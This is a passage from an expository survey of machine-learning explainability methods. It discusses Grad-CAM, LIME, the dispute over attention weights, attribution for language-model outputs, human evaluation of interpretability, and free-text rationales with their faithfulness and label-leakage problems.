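The result is a coarse map, often 14 by 14 cells, of the regions that contain evidence for the class. The map depends strongly on which class the analyst chooses. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for each animal covers that animal, whereas an older gradient method, guided backpropagation, produces nearly the same picture for both. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the method to a network that answers questions about pictures. When they asked for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the lower part of the hydrant and the map for "yellow" covered its cap.

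The Grad-CAM paper judged faithfulness by comparing each method's rankings with those from occlusion on 2,510 pictures. Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. It also takes much less computation than occlusion, which reruns the network for every position of the square that hides part of the picture. But a correlation of 0.254 is still weak, so Grad-CAM is not a good substitute for occlusion when a user wants to know how hiding part of a picture affects the model's output.

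A better argument for the method is that it helped researchers find a fault in a model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and it scored only 82 per cent on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90 per cent. Counting the men and women in the training pictures would also have revealed the imbalance, but someone would have had to suspect it first.

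### Fitting a simple formula nearby

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, changes many features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by splitting the input into pieces that a person can understand, such as words or patches of similar pixels. LIME makes thousands of copies of the input, masks a random selection of pieces in each, and runs the model on all of them. Every copy z gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x:

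weight(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Finally, LIME fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, giving the most influence to the copies with the largest weights and using at most K pieces, often ten or fewer. The scores are the coefficients of the short formula that best imitates the model around this input. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on any classifier.

"Not bad" has only four possible copies, so sampling is unnecessary and the effect of the weights is easy to see. In the table below, the copy with both words masked has the weight shown and the other three have weight 1.

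| Weight on the fully masked copy | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.125 |
| approaching 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

When all copies of the review have equal weight, the fit gives the Shapley values. As the weight on the fully masked copy goes to zero, the fit approaches the occlusion scores. The word "bad" can therefore count against the review, for it, or not at all, depending on how the copies are weighted, which is independent of the model.

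None of these formulas describes the model well. With equal weights, the formula is off by 0.175 on all four probabilities. Without the fully masked copy, it fits the other three exactly but predicts a probability of −0.2 for the blank review, where the model gives 0.5. A sum of separate effects cannot represent one word reversing the effect of another. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fail where the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest showing users how well the formula fits, which would be a useful warning here.

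Sarpong and Commey put the underlying problem as a question that the user of LIME or occlusion has to answer: "Which neighbourhood is local?" In LIME, the answer depends on σ and the distance measure. LIME's explanations also vary because it samples at random. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies have little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees, arguing that the uncertainty is large enough to cast doubt on individual explanations and that users should not overlook it.

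There is nonetheless good evidence that LIME finds the right features in models simple enough to check. Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable models, logistic regressions and decision trees, to use at most ten words for any prediction. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average. A rival procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. The models were small, so the test does not establish that LIME does as well on a large network.

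LIME also exposed a flaw in a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. For one message, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. These scores looked odd but described the model fairly. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent, not far above guessing.

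### The dispute over attention

When a language model processes a word, a mechanism called attention assigns weights to the other words, which determine how much information the model takes from each. These weights look like ready-made attributions. They are positive, add up to 1, and can be read from the model without extra computation. In the 2010s, many researchers displayed them as explanations.

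In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested this practice on networks that classify texts, answer questions and compare sentences. They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effects of leaving out single words, and usually found only weak agreement. They then replaced the attention weights while keeping the rest of each network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, and for many inputs they could construct very different weights that gave almost the same output. They argued that attention cannot be the reason for a network's answer if the network would have given the same answer with its attention on other words.

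Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the replacement weights did not come from any trained network. The same training produces the attention weights and the layers that use them, so swapping the weights for one input at a time shows little about what a real model could do. They instead trained whole new models to imitate the original predictions while attending as differently as possible, and this proved harder than changing the weights input by input. In another experiment they forced all the weights to be equal. Accuracy hardly fell on some datasets, so attention contributed little there and those datasets were unsuitable for testing whether it explains predictions. They also transferred attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. The original weights helped it more than the imitation models'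 weights did, which suggests that the originals carried real information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may provide one explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one.

Vafa and colleagues summarise the later literature as finding that attention is generally unfaithful, though it may be plausible. They also mention that attention weights mix information from several words, a difficulty that neither side's experiments remove. By the time a network attends to the position of "bad", that position may already contain information about "not", so a large weight there could reflect either word. Attention weights are part of the model's computation, but finding out whether a word mattered still requires changing the word.

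### Explaining a long answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it makes a separate prediction for each one. An answer of 300 tokens therefore offers 300 outputs to explain, as well as the answer as a whole. For the whole answer, the usual choice is to add up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log p(answer | prompt) = Σ over t of log p(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

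As with "Le chien est noir", the analyst also has to decide whether to score the model's own earlier words. Nguyen points out that this decision can determine the fix for an invented fact in a summary. Scores on the earlier words suggest adjusting how the model chooses words, while scores on the source document alone may reveal a passage that led to the error. In Nguyen's tests, the two approaches ranked the prompt's words differently, and on average only about half of their top five words were the same.

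Attributions depend even on which measure of the model's output they explain. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and then converts these scores into probabilities. Nguyen explained the same tokens through the logit, the probability and the logarithm of the probability, and the rank correlations between the resulting attributions were only 0.47 to 0.62. Unlike the logit, the probability and its logarithm also depend on the scores of competing tokens, so a prompt word that lowers a competitor's score can receive a high attribution for those two but not for the logit.

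Some recent methods score every earlier token for each token of the answer. *TokenShapley* (2025) does this with Shapley values, for systems that answer questions from documents. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduce Grad-ELLM, which carries the idea behind Grad-CAM over to language models. In each layer, token i receives the score

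Hᵢ = max(0, Σ over c of w_c λᵢ v_ic)

Here v_ic is component c of the information that token i passes on, λᵢ is a softened version of its attention weight, and w_c is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to component c of the attention mechanism's output. Attention is thus one factor in a measure of sensitivity. In a negative film review, Grad-ELLM marked the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tended to mark only "positive" or a neighbouring word. Across two models, Llama and Mistral, it had the best average on one of two removal tests, but no method dominated on the other.

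Vafa and colleagues look instead for the smallest set of earlier words from which the model would still predict the same next word. Their procedure starts with no words and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of that prediction. In a sentence reporting that the Supreme Court had turned down a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty, the language model GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality". The method highlights words without scoring them, and it shows which words are enough for the prediction, not which ones would change the prediction if removed. GPT-2 also handled incomplete text poorly. When it received only "the", in any position but the first, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". The researchers therefore had to train it further on texts with missing words. This did not reduce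 its accuracy on complete texts, but strictly speaking the explanations describe the retrained model.

Token scores for a long answer form a table too big to read, so many researchers work with sentences. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores between all the tokens of one sentence and all the tokens of another. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adds the token scores within each sentence when it compares methods. The choice between adding and averaging can reverse a ranking. Suppose a 20-word sentence has one word with a score of 0.4 and zeros elsewhere, and a two-word sentence has a score of 0.05 on each word. The long sentence ranks higher by total (0.4 against 0.1) but lower by average (0.02 against 0.05). Occlusion and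 LIME avoid the problem because they can leave out a whole sentence and measure the effect directly.

The amount of computation depends on the method and on what the analyst wants to explain. For a prompt of 200 words and an answer of 300 tokens, occlusion takes 200 extra evaluations, each of which yields new probabilities for all 300 tokens. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass if she wants to explain the answer as a whole, but 300 if she wants separate scores for each token of the answer.

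Gradients have a further problem in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. A small change in the input can switch a token to different sub-networks, causing a jump in the output that gradients don't capture. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to such a model with 200 steps. The scores should add up to the change in the model's output, but their sum was typically off by 47 per cent. Keeping the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the error to 17 per cent.

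Many commercial models are available only through a service that returns text, with no gradients or attention weights and sometimes no probabilities. LIME can still work with these models. Rezaee and colleagues built a version that leaves out sentences of the prompt, has the model answer again, and measures how much the new answer differs from the original sentence. Their prompts had about 15 sentences, which gives 32,768 possible subsets, and they limited LIME to 1,000 queries per prompt.

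Their own method first collects 20,000 answers from the model and trains a network to distinguish matching pairs of prompts and answers from mismatched ones. A second, smaller network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best match a given sentence of the answer. After that, explanations require no further queries, so the method uses fewer queries in total than LIME once a user has explained more than 20 prompts. It was slightly less accurate than LIME, though. The researchers measured how much of the original answer sentence survived when the model saw only the selected prompt sentences, and subtracted how much survived when it saw only the others. The difference was 0.108 for Llama and 0.228 for a second model, Gemma, compared with 0.131 and 0.250 for LIME.

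Using the small network also means giving up the principle that makes these methods attractive, measuring the model's response to changes, because the network explains a prompt without changing it. In one example, someone asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five." For one sentence of the answer, the network gave the added request 0.82 and the question 0.18, while two large language models that the researchers asked for scores gave the question 0.70 and 0.80. Deciding between them would require leaving out each sentence of the prompt in turn and querying the model again.

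## The case for testing explanations on people

A reader can have an exact list of Shapley values and still be unable to tell whether to trust the prediction. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". On that definition, no theorem about an attribution method can establish that its explanations are good. Someone has to give the explanations to people who have a task to do and measure how well they do it.

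### What an explanation is for

Many systems need no explanation. An ad server does little harm when it picks the wrong ad, and engineers have tested aircraft collision avoidance thoroughly enough to trust it. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, explanations are needed when developers can't write down everything they want from a system. A bank may want its lending to be fair without having a formula for fairness that covers every case, so a person has to look at how the model decides and judge for herself. The explanation she needs depends on what the formula leaves out and on her time and training. A doctor making a decision at a patient's bedside has much less time to read than a scientist conducting a study.

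Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore sort evaluations by how closely they match real use. The closest is an experiment with the intended users, such as doctors who use the explanation to diagnose patients. As a baseline, they suggest measuring how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. A cheaper option is to give laypeople a simplified task. The cheapest involves no people and measures a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a model. They consider this last kind most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in.

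They also complain that most evaluations rely on "you'll know it when you see it". They see some merit in this, since people are the right judges of what people can understand. But it gives no way to compare a short list of words with a short list of examples, or to tell whether both suit the same job.

### The complaint about face validity

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) put part of this programme into practice. They ran user experiments on decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, and wrote all the rules themselves. They didn't test any feature attributions.

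Narayanan and colleagues discuss attribution in their review of related work, where they remark that the algorithms are sophisticated but the measures of interpretability often are not. They say researchers commonly settle for face validity, meaning that "this result makes sense to the human reader", and they name three papers as examples. The first introduced LIME. The second, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), trains a network to highlight a few words that are enough for an accurate prediction. The third is the 2015 study that found the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma.

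The complaint is too harsh on the first two papers. Lei and colleagues compared their highlights with sentences that people had marked in beer reviews, and reached 96 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for a network with attention. This is a proper measurement, but only of plausibility, which is whether the highlights fall where people would put them. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments in which people used explanations to choose a classifier, improve one or find its fault. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves listed both papers as examples of evaluation in an application.

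The complaint fits the field as a whole better. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and counted only 128 (0.7 per cent) that had tested an explanation on people. That is surely an underestimate, because they read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user experiment" or "human evaluation", and their search terms omitted "user study", a very common name for such a test. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences. By that count, 11 per cent included a user study, while 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners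 who had used explanation methods. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only four had run a user study.

### Meals and medicines for aliens

People bring their own knowledge to real decisions, which makes the effect of an explanation hard to isolate. A doctor who notices a wrong treatment may be relying on her training rather than the explanation. Narayanan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants about fictional aliens. In one version of the experiments, a computer supposedly recommends meals to an alien, and in the other it recommends medicines with made-up names such as Aerove and Adenon. Every question concerns a different alien, so participants can't learn any one alien's tastes.

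Each question shows facts about the alien, a recommendation and a set of rules. The participant decides whether the recommendation fits the facts and the rules, a task called verification. In one question, the first rule defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing". It is the weekend and the alien is coughing, so "weekend" and "windy" both apply, and under the last rule a meal of fruit and grains fits.

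The researchers varied the size of the rule set, the number of new concepts such as "windy", and how often the terms describing the alien recurred in the rules. Each variation had two versions, making six experiments. For each experiment, they recruited 100 people online and kept the 70 to 88 who passed the practice questions. They asked participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and analysed response times only for correct answers.

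| Change to the rules | Recipes, seconds | Medicines, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | +3.77 | +3.30 |
| one more new concept | +8.44 | +4.60 |
| one more repetition of a term | +2.40 | +2.13 |
| concepts left implicit | −15.3 | −11.8 |

All these effects are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, except repetition in the medicine version. When a concept is left implicit, the explanation spells out "checking the news or coughing" wherever it would otherwise say "windy". Participants were much faster without the short name, although Narayanan and colleagues had expected it to save time. Defining the name adds a line, which may account for some of the difference, and also makes the reader combine two lines to get one answer.

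Accuracy changed little. In the medicine version it fell slightly with each extra line and rose slightly with each new concept, and no other effect on it was significant. This is unsurprising, because the experiments excluded people who failed the practice questions and let the rest take as long as they liked. So although the experiments are good evidence about what makes rules slow to use, they are weak evidence about what makes people misread them.

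### Predicting the output and changing the input

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments with two more tasks. In the simulation task, participants see the alien and the rules and work out a recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual task, they see a recommendation and a change to one of the facts, such as "anxious" in place of "hoarse", and decide whether the change would affect the recommendation's correctness. An auditor does something similar when she asks whether a model would have made the same prediction for a person of another race.

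The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept between 52 and 70. The counterfactual task was the hardest. In the experiments on size, it took 13.7 seconds longer than simulation in the recipe version and 21 seconds longer in the medicine version, and participants got it wrong more often. New concepts again added the most time of any kind of complexity, about 6 seconds each. Over the whole range tested, new concepts added around 20 seconds, greater size around 10, and repetition a few at most. This order was the same for all the tasks and in both versions. Designers of decision sets had been trying to reduce the overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest they pay more attention to length and new concepts.

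The times varied more between the two studies than the order did. An extra line added more than 3 seconds in the first study and about 1 second in the second, although mostly the same researchers ran both with similar rules. A designer can use these results to decide what to cut first, but not to predict how long someone will need.

Lage and colleagues conclude from the agreement between tasks that researchers could often use only the simplest one. But the rule sets and participants were similar throughout, so agreement was likely. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), an earlier paper from the same group, used people's responses to guide the choice of model and found that different measures of simplicity seemed to suit different datasets.

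### From rules to lists of scores

Length must matter for scores too if a reader wants to confirm that they add up to the prediction. At 3.5 seconds an item, reading the scores for a 200-word prompt would take almost 12 minutes, though neither study tested more than ten lines of rules. Few people would read scores that way. A reader of rules can't safely stop early, because the next line may be the one that applies. Scores can be listed largest first, so that a reader can stop after a handful, or shown in a heatmap, which displays hundreds at once. Ribeiro and colleagues showed people no more than six or ten words per explanation.

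Stopping early has a drawback that the rule experiments couldn't measure. Suppose the scores of a prompt's ten highest-scoring words add up to 0.2 and the other 190 words score 0.001 each. The words the reader never sees together contribute 0.19, almost as much as the ten she sees.

Attributions can introduce new concepts when the analyst groups features to shorten the list. If one score for "financial stress" replaces the scores for five columns of a loan application, the reader has to find out which columns it covers, just as participants had to look up "windy". Reading all five scores might be quicker. However, the alien rules used concepts that nobody had met before, whereas a loan officer may well find "financial stress" easier to understand than its parts. The baseline is also a new concept, and she needs it to interpret every score.

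The biggest difference is that a decision set gives an output for any input its rules cover, whereas an attribution covers a single input. For "not bad", the Shapley values were 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", measured from a baseline of 0.5 with both words masked. A participant can easily verify the model's probability of "positive", since 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.7. If the participant has to predict the probability with only "bad" masked, it would be natural to remove the −0.05 and answer 0.75, but the model's actual probability is 0.4. Good results on verification therefore don't imply good results on the counterfactual task, even for a reader who makes no arithmetic mistakes.

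### A correct check of a false explanation

The alien experiments did not use a machine-learning model. Narayanan and colleagues explain that their rules "could have been machine-generated, but were in fact generated by us", and they counted an answer as correct if it followed from those rules. This is a sensible way to study how people read rules, but it doesn't test whether an explanation is true of a model.

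Suppose a lender's model approves applicants by postcode alone, but the explanation offered is "high income → approve". The model approves an applicant with a high income and an expensive postcode. Anyone can quickly confirm that the output fits the input and the explanation, although the explanation is false. A method that produced only false explanations of this kind could get a perfect score on verification. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe what Lage and colleagues call human-interpretability as readability, and distinguish it from both plausibility and faithfulness.

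In their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues described their rules as explanations, which in practice might approximate a neural network. In the conference paper, they described the rules as the model itself. The second description removes the difficulty, because someone who follows the rules correctly has followed the model. The same solution isn't available for attributions, since a list of scores is never the model it explains.

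A better test compares people's answers with the model's real outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a version in which participants see an explanation and an input, then predict what the model does. In the earlier lending example, someone who believed the false income rule would predict approval for a rich applicant from a cheap postcode, and would be wrong. The test has to include applicants like this, because income and postcode go together for 90 per cent of people in the example, so in a random sample the false rule would predict the model correctly 90 per cent of the time.

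Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely enough. A loan applicant, for example, can't act on the explanation that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger, even if it is true. They consider faithfulness unnecessary only for a user who just wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

### Simple tasks and real decisions

Even a simulation test with a real model would measure how well people predict the model's output, and people rarely want an explanation for that purpose. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from such prediction tasks, which they call proxy tasks, carry over to decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the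 nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and its explanations showed either four similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62 per cent preferred the similar meals. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with the help of the AI's recommendations and explanations. Of those who saw explanations, 63 per cent preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time with similar meals and only 48 per cent with ingredient lists. The proxy task had not shown this gap, and most people in the second experiment preferred the kind of explanation with which they did worse when the AI was wrong. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the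 same main results.

They suspect that the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but people who judge a meal can simply accept the recommendation. If so, the alien experiments have the same weakness as the prediction task, since participants had to read the rules to answer any question, whereas a busy loan officer can ignore a list of scores.

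Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to work out how much an explanation could improve a decision. A decision involves possible actions a, an unknown state of the world s, and a utility u(a, s), which is the value of each action in each state. For someone who has the information V and reasons perfectly, the expected utility is

R(V) = average over v of { max over a of E[ u(a, s) | V = v ] }

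The value of the information is R(V) − R(∅), where R(V) is the best expected utility a decision-maker can achieve with it and R(∅) is the best she can achieve without it. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a doctor is deciding whether to do a biopsy, which has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Doing nothing has a utility of 0.5. If 40 per cent of patients have the disease and the doctor has no further information, she should never do a biopsy, and her expected utility is 0.5. Now suppose an X-ray divides the patients into two equal groups, in which 70 and 10 per cent have the disease. She should do a biopsy on the first group only, which gives an expected utility of ½(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.6, so the X-ray is worth 0.1. From hospital records, Guo and colleagues estimated a value of about 0.12 for the patient's data.

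An explanation that a program derives from the X-ray and the model's prediction adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who already has both. Guo and colleagues prove this in general. Explanations can improve decisions only because people fail to extract everything from the data they have. In the example, an explanation can add at most 0.1, and only 0.02 for a doctor who already reaches 0.58 on her own. Researchers can calculate this limit before they recruit anybody, which may save them from testing an explanation on a task where it could hardly help. To measure the actual gain, they still need an experiment that compares people with and without the explanation.

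An explanation scores well on this measure if it improves decisions, whether or not it is faithful, so Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights would do well. An auditor needs a task in which the unknown state is a fact about the model, such as whether it uses postcodes. Even a perfect reasoner can learn something new from an attribution in such a task, because a method like LIME runs the model on thousands of inputs that she hasn't seen. A false explanation can also lead her to the wrong answer. But the researchers can't check her answer unless they know the truth about the model, so they may have to build a fault into it themselves.

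## The case for explaining in words

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) discusses a quiz question about what would not be true of a basketball that has a hole in it but keeps its general shape. The options are "punctured", "popular in america", "full of air", "gone" and "round", and the right answer is "full of air". People reach this answer using a fact that isn't in the question. A rationale from one dataset supplies it: "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it."

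An attribution cannot include this fact, because it scores only what is in the input. It might give high scores to "hole", "not" and "shape", and the scores might be right. An analyst could confirm by occlusion that the model loses confidence in "full of air" when "hole" is missing. But the scores don't show why a hole counts in favour of that answer. Readers will probably fill in the fact about air without noticing, and the model may have used something else. Perhaps it has only learned that people often mention air when they write about balls. The word "shape" rules out "round", but an analyst would need a second attribution, for "round", to discover this.

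Defenders of attribution can fairly reply that scores are meant to describe what the input contributed, not what the model knows. For a review like "not bad", that is most of what a reader wants to know, but for the basketball example it leaves out the main step. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example: "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". Here "they" means the city government, since governments sometimes fear violence from protesters. No group of words in the sentence gives that reason, so even a perfect highlight would be an incomplete explanation.

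### Relations, negation and steps

Sentences can also express things that scores cannot, even when all the relevant words are in the input. In one example from the e-SNLI dataset, the first sentence describes a child laughing in a swing with a woman behind her, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The second doesn't follow from the first, and the rationale is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." Highlighting those four nouns would be equally consistent with a model accepting or rejecting the inference.

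Other explanations need several steps. *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021) includes a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, with the options outside, in a park, on a roof, in a tree and in the air. The rationale starts with the purpose of a frisbee, skimming through the air, which supports the right answer. It then gives a reason against each of the other options, because a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time, and on a roof or in a tree only after play.

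None of this makes the sentences true of the model, and a rationale with five claims can be wrong in five places.

### Learning from people's explanations

The first systems learned to explain by imitating people. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed 6,325 online workers labelled sentence pairs, like the one about the race dog, from a collection of 570,000. Workers highlighted the words that seemed essential, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words and some others. Software rejected very short answers and copies of the input. The researchers also sent back the 11 per cent of explanations that followed an empty template, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". In a sample of 1,000, the final error rate was just under 10 per cent.

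Explanations are also useful alongside labels because a model is less likely to get them right through a shortcut. Camburu and colleagues found that a model given only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right, because certain words are associated with particular labels ("nobody" is common in contradictions). When they trained the same kind of model to write explanations, again from the second sentence alone, only about 7 in 100 were correct. A correct explanation is therefore some evidence that the model used both sentences, though not that it used the explanation to choose the label.

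For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), Rajani, McCann and colleagues collected explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Their dataset, CoS-E, is rough. In one example found by Narang and colleagues, the question is what to fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer", and the explanation is "health complications". Aggarwal and colleagues then wrote new explanations for the same questions, covering the wrong options as well as the right one. The explanations in their dataset, ECQA, average 50 words, compared with 7 in CoS-E.

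The workers on all three datasets knew the correct answer and wrote justifications for it, so a model trained on their explanations learns to do the same.

Narang and colleagues trained a language model on such data with few modifications. When the input began with "explain", it learned to write the label and then a reason, as in "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Raters judged that 90 per cent of its explanations on e-SNLI supported the label, compared with 78 per cent of the human-written ones. The researchers nonetheless warned that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

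### Reasons on request, and reasons first

Larger models made most of this training unnecessary. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave the language model GPT-3 between 8 and 24 worked examples, then asked it to explain the correct answer to a new question. To explain why a dog carrying an object in the snow is not asleep in its dog house, it wrote "A dog cannot carry something while asleep". When the researchers wrote the examples themselves, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation to the one in CoS-E 79 per cent of the time and preferred the CoS-E explanation 7 per cent of the time. Against ECQA the result was about even, and against e-SNLI raters preferred the human explanations by 50 per cent to 41. But the researchers supplied the answers, so the comparison shows how well GPT-3 could justify an answer, not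 whether it could describe its own decisions.

At about the same time, chain-of-thought prompting moved the explanation ahead of the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) uses worked examples that include intermediate steps, and the model then writes its own steps before answering. This improved results on arithmetic and commonsense problems. The paper describes the steps as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but states that fully accounting for the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

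These systems are now obsolete. Current language models explain an answer when a user asks, without worked examples, and the leading ones usually write out reasoning before they answer a hard question. Developers still train small models on rationales, but larger models can now replace the online workers. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), for example, trains a small model to detect misinformation and explain its verdicts, using larger language models as teachers.

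*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a model's written reasoning to a person thinking out loud. The reasoning is already in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate it from numbers inside the network. The comparison applies only where the model uses the written steps to reach its answer. If a user asks for reasons afterwards, as in Anthropic's example of a model asked how it added 36 and 59, the explanation cannot have helped to produce the answer.

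### Pipelines and joint models

How much a rationale can guarantee depends on how the system connects it to the answer.

| Order of writing | What the answer can depend on |
|---|---|
| answer, then rationale | the question |
| rationale, then answer from both | the question and the rationale |
| rationale, then answer from the rationale alone | the rationale |

A joint model writes both the answer and the rationale, in either order. If the answer comes first, the rationale can at least address that answer, but the two may still have different origins. If the rationale comes first, it can influence the answer, but the model may also produce the answer from the question alone. Tests are needed to determine whether the two are linked, and *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) presents some.

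A pipeline uses two models. The first reads the question and writes a rationale, and the second sees the rationale (with the answer options, if there are any) but not the question:

rationale = h(question), answer = g(rationale)

This guarantees that two questions that produce the same rationale and have the same options get the same answer. Anyone can also edit the rationale and see how the answer changes.

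The guarantee does not cover how the first model arrived at the rationale. It may choose "full of air" because of some crude association and then write a sentence about holes that leads the second model to the same answer. The second model's answer would still depend on the sentence, but the sentence would not be the reason for the first model's choice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, showed that something of this kind is possible in pipelines that pass on highlights. They trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, where chance is 50 per cent, it was right 69 per cent of the time for one system and 54 per cent for another. This doesn't prove that the second model used the positions, but nothing prevented it from doing so. Sentences leave at least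 as much room for such signals.

A pipeline also makes the task harder, because the model that predicts the answer is given only the rationale and the options and has to infer the question. In an example from Wiegreffe and colleagues, the question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." On the five-option version of CoS-E, a model given the human-written rationale without the question was right 69 per cent of the time, and one given both was right 81 per cent of the time. On e-SNLI the gap was only one percentage point, because Camburu and colleagues had asked for explanations that made sense on their own.

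Camburu and colleagues built both designs. Their joint model got 84.0 per cent of labels right, and 35 per cent of its explanations for those correct labels were also correct. Their best pipeline got 81.7 per cent of labels right, with 64 per cent of explanations correct by the same measure. The comparison is uneven because they selected the joint model for its labels alone, and the best pipeline had an attention mechanism that the joint model lacked. Without attention, the pipeline's share of correct explanations was 50 per cent.

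Rajani and colleagues used the design in the middle row of the table, in which one model writes the rationale and another reads it together with the question. Accuracy on their validation questions rose from 64 to 73 per cent, so the rationales evidently contained something useful, but this design lacks the pipeline's guarantee.

### Rationales that restate the answer

A rationale can help a model find the right answer just by naming it, which researchers call label leakage. For a question about where to find a cheap book, one rationale in the CoS-E dataset reads "discount shop retail shop", and the answer is "discount store".

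Sun and colleagues' main finding is that 88 per cent of ECQA rationales provide background knowledge that helps a person understand the answer, while only 7 per cent of CoS-E rationales do. The individual studies in the paper give somewhat different figures. When raters compared the two datasets on 120 questions, they found background in 86 per cent of ECQA rationales and 30 per cent of CoS-E ones. One of the researchers sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by hand and found background in 12 per cent. The raters' standards also seem to have shifted with the comparison. When they saw the human-written rationales for the same 120 questions next to machine-written ones, they found background in 63 per cent of the ECQA rationales and 46 per cent of the CoS-E ones. ECQA is clearly the better dataset, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

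Leakage and emptiness are different faults. From the rationale and the options alone, people could pick the right answer for 78 per cent of ECQA questions and 43 per cent of CoS-E questions, so the more informative dataset leaks more. Sun and colleagues do not regard this as a problem for readers, since an explanation naturally leads to its conclusion. It is a problem for automatic scoring. A common method trains one model to answer with the rationale and another to answer without it, and then compares them:

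score = average of [ log p(answer | question, rationale) − log p(answer | question) ]

By this measure "The answer is True" is an excellent rationale.

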